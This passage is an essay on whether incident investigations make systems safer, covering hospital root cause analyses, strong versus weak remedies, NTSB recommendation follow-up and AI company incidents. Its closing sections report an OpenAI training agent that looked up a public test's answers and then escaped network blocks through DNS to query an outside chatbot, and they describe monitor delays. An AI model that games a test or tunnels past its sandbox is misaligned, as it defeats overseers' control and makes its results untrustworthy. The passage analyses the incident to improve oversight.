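In 2001, Denmark changed its law to protect air traffic controllers who reported their own mistakes. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. But the law also made reporting compulsory and punished people who failed to report, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the protection.

Some evidence suggests that people can be open without a special privilege. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the care had been poor. Lawsuits later fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000 patient visits. Malpractice claims were falling across Michigan at the time, so the programme may not explain the whole drop, but openness evidently did not cause the surge in lawsuits that lawyers often fear.

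Schwarcz and colleagues also found that companies regularly commission security assessments before any break-in, although privilege rarely covers them. Most interviewees thought the benefits of finding a weakness clearly outweighed the legal risk. Lawyers still toned down some of these assessments, so the lack of privilege affected what people wrote more than whether they looked for problems.

One insurer tried discussing break-ins with clients only after it had paid their claims, when honesty could no longer cost them the payout. The clients and their lawyers often still withheld information, perhaps because the insurer could refuse to renew the policy. Similarly, a law that keeps an AI engineer's statements out of court may not make her candid if she expects her employer to read them.

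## Do investigations make systems safer?

An investigation prevents harm only if somebody acts on its findings and the resulting changes work. Health care offers the most direct evidence, because hospitals have investigated thousands of injuries with similar methods and researchers have studied the reports. Transport safety boards keep better records of what happened to their recommendations.

### What hospitals got from root cause analysis

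After a serious injury, a hospital team interviews staff, reconstructs the events, looks for underlying causes and recommends changes. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* explains that the Joint Commission, which accredits more than 22,000 American healthcare organisations, requires such analyses. A 2008 literature review by Katherine Percarpio and colleagues found only a handful of case studies that had measured whether the analyses had any effect, and fewer still that had measured patients' health. In a later study of 139 American veterans' medical centres, Percarpio and a colleague found that centres doing the fewest analyses tended to have more complications after surgery. But a well-run hospital probably does more analyses and also has fewer complications for other reasons.

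In 2017 the physician Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues published a study of 302 analyses done over eight years at one American teaching hospital. Teams had proposed 731 solutions, most commonly training (20 per cent), changes to a process (19.6 per cent) and reinforcing an existing policy (15.2 per cent). Several types of event kept happening despite repeated analyses. This is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the analyses failed, since the events might have become rarer.

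Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argued in the same year that root cause analysis itself was partly to blame, because teams look for a single root cause, study one event in one hospital, choose weak remedies and seldom find out whether they worked. Only two of the 21 studies in a 2020 systematic review by Jimmy Martin-Delgado and colleagues concluded that root cause analysis had improved patient safety.

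Charles, Hood and colleagues (2016), in *How to perform a root cause analysis*, write that root cause analysis has reduced surgical errors in many specialties "if performed thoroughly". That condition makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can attribute any failure to a lack of thoroughness. Critics also sometimes overstate their case. *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, a study of health workers' views, states that current reviews clearly do not effectively reduce preventable harm. Rates of harm have improved little, but nobody knows how high they would be without investigations.

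### Weak and strong remedies

Safety specialists at the US Department of Veterans Affairs ranked remedies by how much they depend on people's memory and attention. The last column of this table applies the same idea to AI.

| Strength | How the remedy works | In a hospital | At an AI company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Makes the error impossible or harmless | A connector that fits only the correct tube | An agent's account has no permission to delete records |
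| Medium | Makes the error easier to avoid or catch | A checklist or extra staff | A monitor alerts a person who can stop the run |
| Weak | Relies on people to remember | Training or a new policy | A reminder to take warnings seriously |

An organisation may adopt both weak and strong remedies after the same accident. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle in Norristown, Pennsylvania, ran into the post at the end of its track. The line's operator reminded employees to stay focused, which is a weak remedy, but it also adopted a strong one by installing devices that automatically brake a train that goes too far.

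Hospital investigations recommend few strong remedies. Peter Hibbert and colleagues graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria, and rated 8 per cent strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. In *Our first review*, Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020) graded 760 recommendations from two years of serious events in Hong Kong's public hospitals, and rated 2 per cent strong and 82 per cent weak. The proportions depend partly on how the graders applied the categories, so the gap between Victoria and Hong Kong may not mean much. *Implementation of the patient safety incident guideline in district health services*, a study of 16 facilities in South Africa's Western Cape, found that staff usually closed investigations of the most severe incidents within days, but that the system still focused mainly on people's behaviour.

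Teams have understandable reasons for choosing training over redesign. A ward manager can arrange a training session next week, while redesigning a pump requires a manufacturer, a budget and perhaps a regulator.

The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on trials, but one American example supports it. Veterans' hospitals pooled their investigations of suicides on psychiatric wards and found that many patients had used fixtures in the building, a pattern they could see only by looking at many deaths together. From 2007 the hospitals used a checklist to find and remove such hazards, instead of asking nurses to be more vigilant. Suicides on these wards fell from 2.64 to 0.87 per 100,000 admissions, according to a 2012 study by Bradley Watts and colleagues. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements may have contributed.

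### The reforms, and why their effects are hard to measure

In 2015 the National Patient Safety Foundation, an American nonprofit, published guidelines called RCA2, short for "root cause analysis and actions". Teams following RCA2 choose which events to investigate based on the risk they reveal, not only the harm they caused. They propose at least one strong or medium remedy, and give each remedy an owner and a measure of success.

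England stopped treating root cause analysis as the standard method. Its Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF) lets hospitals investigate fewer events in more depth and use simpler reviews for the rest. *The Patient Safety Incident Response 5 Years On* (Couto and Welch, 2026) reports that the National Health Service introduced PSIRF in August 2022 and made it mandatory from autumn 2023, after general agreement that the old framework did not actively encourage learning.

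There is little evidence that investigations make patients safer. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* compares the content of older and newer investigation reports in mental health care. It cites a recent review that found little research linking systems-based investigations to improvements that reduce harm. Better reports are a reasonable goal, but a hospital can write an excellent report without making any changes.

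When accidents are rare, it is also hard to prove that an investigation made them less likely. Suppose a hospital operates on the wrong side of a patient once every two years on average, then changes its procedures. Even if the change does nothing, there is a 37 per cent chance that the next two years will pass without another case. The hospital would need about six years without a case before that chance fell to 5 per cent, and by then it would have new staff, new equipment and several other safety programmes that could also explain the improvement. Hospitals also tend to investigate after an unusually bad period, so their results would often improve anyway. And if staff start to report more errors, the number of recorded errors can rise even as the hospital becomes safer.

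AI developers have an advantage here, because they can rerun a model with and without a remedy. They still have to find out whether the remedy works outside the test.

### What "closed, acceptable" means

The NTSB tracks every recommendation it makes. Its staff evaluate the recipient's replies, and the board's members approve a status. "Closed, acceptable" means the recipient did what the board asked or achieved the same aim another way. "Open, unacceptable" means the board isn't satisfied with the response and is still pressing for action.

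According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*, the board closed 113 recommendations that year as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable. That is a success rate of 90 per cent, but only among the recommendations the board chose to close. At the end of the year, 197 recommendations to the transport department's agencies and the Coast Guard were still open with an unacceptable response. NHTSA, the car safety regulator, had 62 of them, more than any other agency. The 113 acceptable closures were well below the average of 188 a year since 2021, though the NTSB notes that the number fluctuates.

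A recommendation can be closed as acceptable without evidence that it made anything safer. After an anchor damaged an oil pipeline off California in 2021, the board asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to manage safety more systematically. The regulator issued it in March 2025, and the board counts the recommendation as adopted, although nobody had to show that any company had followed the advice.

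A response that the board rates unacceptable can still be reasonable. The board can recommend whatever it thinks would prevent an accident, while a regulator has to consider the cost and whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

### The recommendations on driver assistance

In 2017, after a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a truck crossing a highway in Williston, Florida, the NTSB asked six carmakers to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for and to find better ways of checking that drivers were paying attention. Five companies replied. Tesla had still not formally answered in October 2021, when the board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk about it.

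In the meantime, the Delray Beach crash of March 2019 repeated the Williston crash almost exactly. In April, another crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon. Both 2019 crashes happened on roads with cross traffic, for which Tesla had not designed Autopilot. If Tesla had blocked Autopilot on such roads, both drivers would have had to steer for themselves and might have watched the road.

The NTSB also asked NHTSA in 2020 to assess whether Autopilot's design posed an unreasonable risk. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in August 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. It is unclear how much the NTSB's request contributed, because NHTSA began its investigation after a series of crashes into parked emergency vehicles. The recall still let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for, so Tesla had not adopted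 the stronger of the two remedies. Because crashes continued, NHTSA opened a new inquiry in April 2024 into whether the recall had worked.

### The 50 recommendations after the Washington collision

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. A year later the NTSB issued 50 recommendations. The most disputed one concerns ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots the positions that nearby aircraft are broadcasting. The board has recommended requiring it since 2008, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has not required it, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz*.

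The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require it, the ROTOR Act, in December 2025. In February the bill fell one vote short of the two-thirds majority it needed in the House. CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision* reports that the Pentagon had withdrawn its support days earlier over costs and security risks. The House preferred its own bill, the ALERT Act, but Homendy and Graham (2026) and their colleagues at the NTSB refused to support the first version because it did not fully carry out the board's recommendations. After lawmakers revised the bill, the board accepted that it would address all 50 recommendations once agencies had completed the required actions, and the House passed it in April by 396 votes to 10. Reuters' *House Panels Advance Sweeping Aviation Safety Bill* (2026) reports Homendy's statement that congressional committees had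 never before approved a bill covering all of the board's recommendations after a major aviation disaster.

This influence had not yet produced a law. In July, Homendy (2026) wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* that the country was "no closer today" to closing many of the gaps. On 17 November, leaders of the two chambers agreed in principle to require ADS-B In on civilian aircraft in busy airspace. By early December they still had not settled the rules for military aircraft, according to AVweb's *Army Delays Resumption of Helicopter Flights Near DCA*. Those rules matter because the Army helicopter was not broadcasting its position on the night of the collision.

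Simpler changes came much sooner. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations in March 2025 and reports that the transport secretary acted on them immediately. KSL's *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* reports that air traffic controllers are no longer allowed to rely solely on pilots to see and avoid each other near the airport. The FAA shares responsibility with Congress for the delay over equipment. Its head told Reuters that the agency could act on ADS-B without legislation but would prefer direction from lawmakers (Shepardson 2026, *NTSB chair urges Congress to pass aviation safety legislation*).

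### What happens after a public inquiry

A public inquiry usually closes when it publishes its report, so it can't keep pressing for action as the NTSB does. The Institute for Government, a British research organisation, counted 68 public inquiries in the United Kingdom between 1990 and 2017. Parliamentary committees had fully followed up only six.

Failing to act on an investigation's recommendations can leave a known danger in place. A fire at Lakanal House in London killed six people in 2009, and in 2013 a coroner recommended that the government revise its guidance on how fire spreads over a building's outside walls. The government had still not published a revision by June 2017, when fire spread over the outside of Grenfell Tower and killed 72 people. The coroner had identified the right danger, though clearer guidance might not have prevented the second fire.

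In November 2023 Australia's government accepted all 56 of the Robodebt commission's recommendations, some of them only "in principle". A year later it was still consulting the public on a legal framework for automated decisions. Acceptance is therefore a poor measure of an inquiry's success. Judging success would require checking whether a welfare recipient who receives a wrong automated bill today can get it corrected more easily than in 2016.

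### OpenAI's August plan and the incident of 20 September

Outsiders can check a company's promise most easily when the result is public, as Willison did with Grok's published prompts. Most of OpenAI's plan after the Hugging Face break-in concerns internal networks, monitoring and training, which are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI brought in outside experts to examine what had happened, but not to test the later repairs. For example, OpenAI said CrowdStrike's task was to validate OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done.

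An agent tested some of them less than four weeks after OpenAI published the plan. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises the company's account. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a public test, downloaded the test's data from the stored copy and looked for the answer there. It then tried to contact an outside chatbot directly, but the network blocked it. The agent found that it could still reach the internet through DNS, the system that converts website names into numerical addresses, and used it to pass questions to a chatbot. It asked for the capital of France to check that the route worked, then sent 18 more questions.

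OpenAI had expected its network to keep the agent off the internet and its monitoring to catch any attempt that succeeded. The network failed much as it had in July, when agents found a new route after the company had blocked the old ones. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments and had testers attack them to find weaknesses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Either the testers missed the DNS route or it appeared afterwards.

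OpenAI detected this incident much faster than the one in July, when agents had internet access for eleven days before it began to investigate. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that this time the monitor raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. However, the run did not stop automatically as it should have, and staff took about two and a half hours to stop it by hand. If the alert was serious enough to fall under OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing, staff missed the limit by about two hours.

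The good response time on 20 September comes from a single run and may not be typical. Mediafax reports that OpenAI later found other runs in which agents had reached outside services through DNS. OpenAI's monitoring had rated some of them as less serious than expected. In some cases, reviewers had assumed that an agent had failed to get out because it had not obtained the information it was looking for.

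The incident shows that OpenAI's confidence in its network was mistaken, even after a serious break-in and weeks of repairs. It doesn't show that the August plan was useless, because OpenAI had not finished parts of it and nobody outside the company knows how many runs stayed within their limits. A company that monitors more closely will also find more incidents, just as a hospital with better reporting records more errors.

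It also supports the ranking of remedies. OpenAI has since added two independent blocks, either of which would have prevented this escape, and limited DNS requests to an approved list. These are strong remedies against this route. Training is harder to rank, though, because training a model changes the component itself, whereas a trained nurse may forget. OpenAI wrote that its reward signal "already correctly penalised this behaviour", yet the agent did it anyway. A developer that relies mainly on such penalties is taking a considerable risk.

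OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again to look for other gaps. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), which leaves OpenAI to judge its own repairs. It could instead let an outside team try to escape a sealed copy of the environment before training restarts, and publish how many attempts succeeded.
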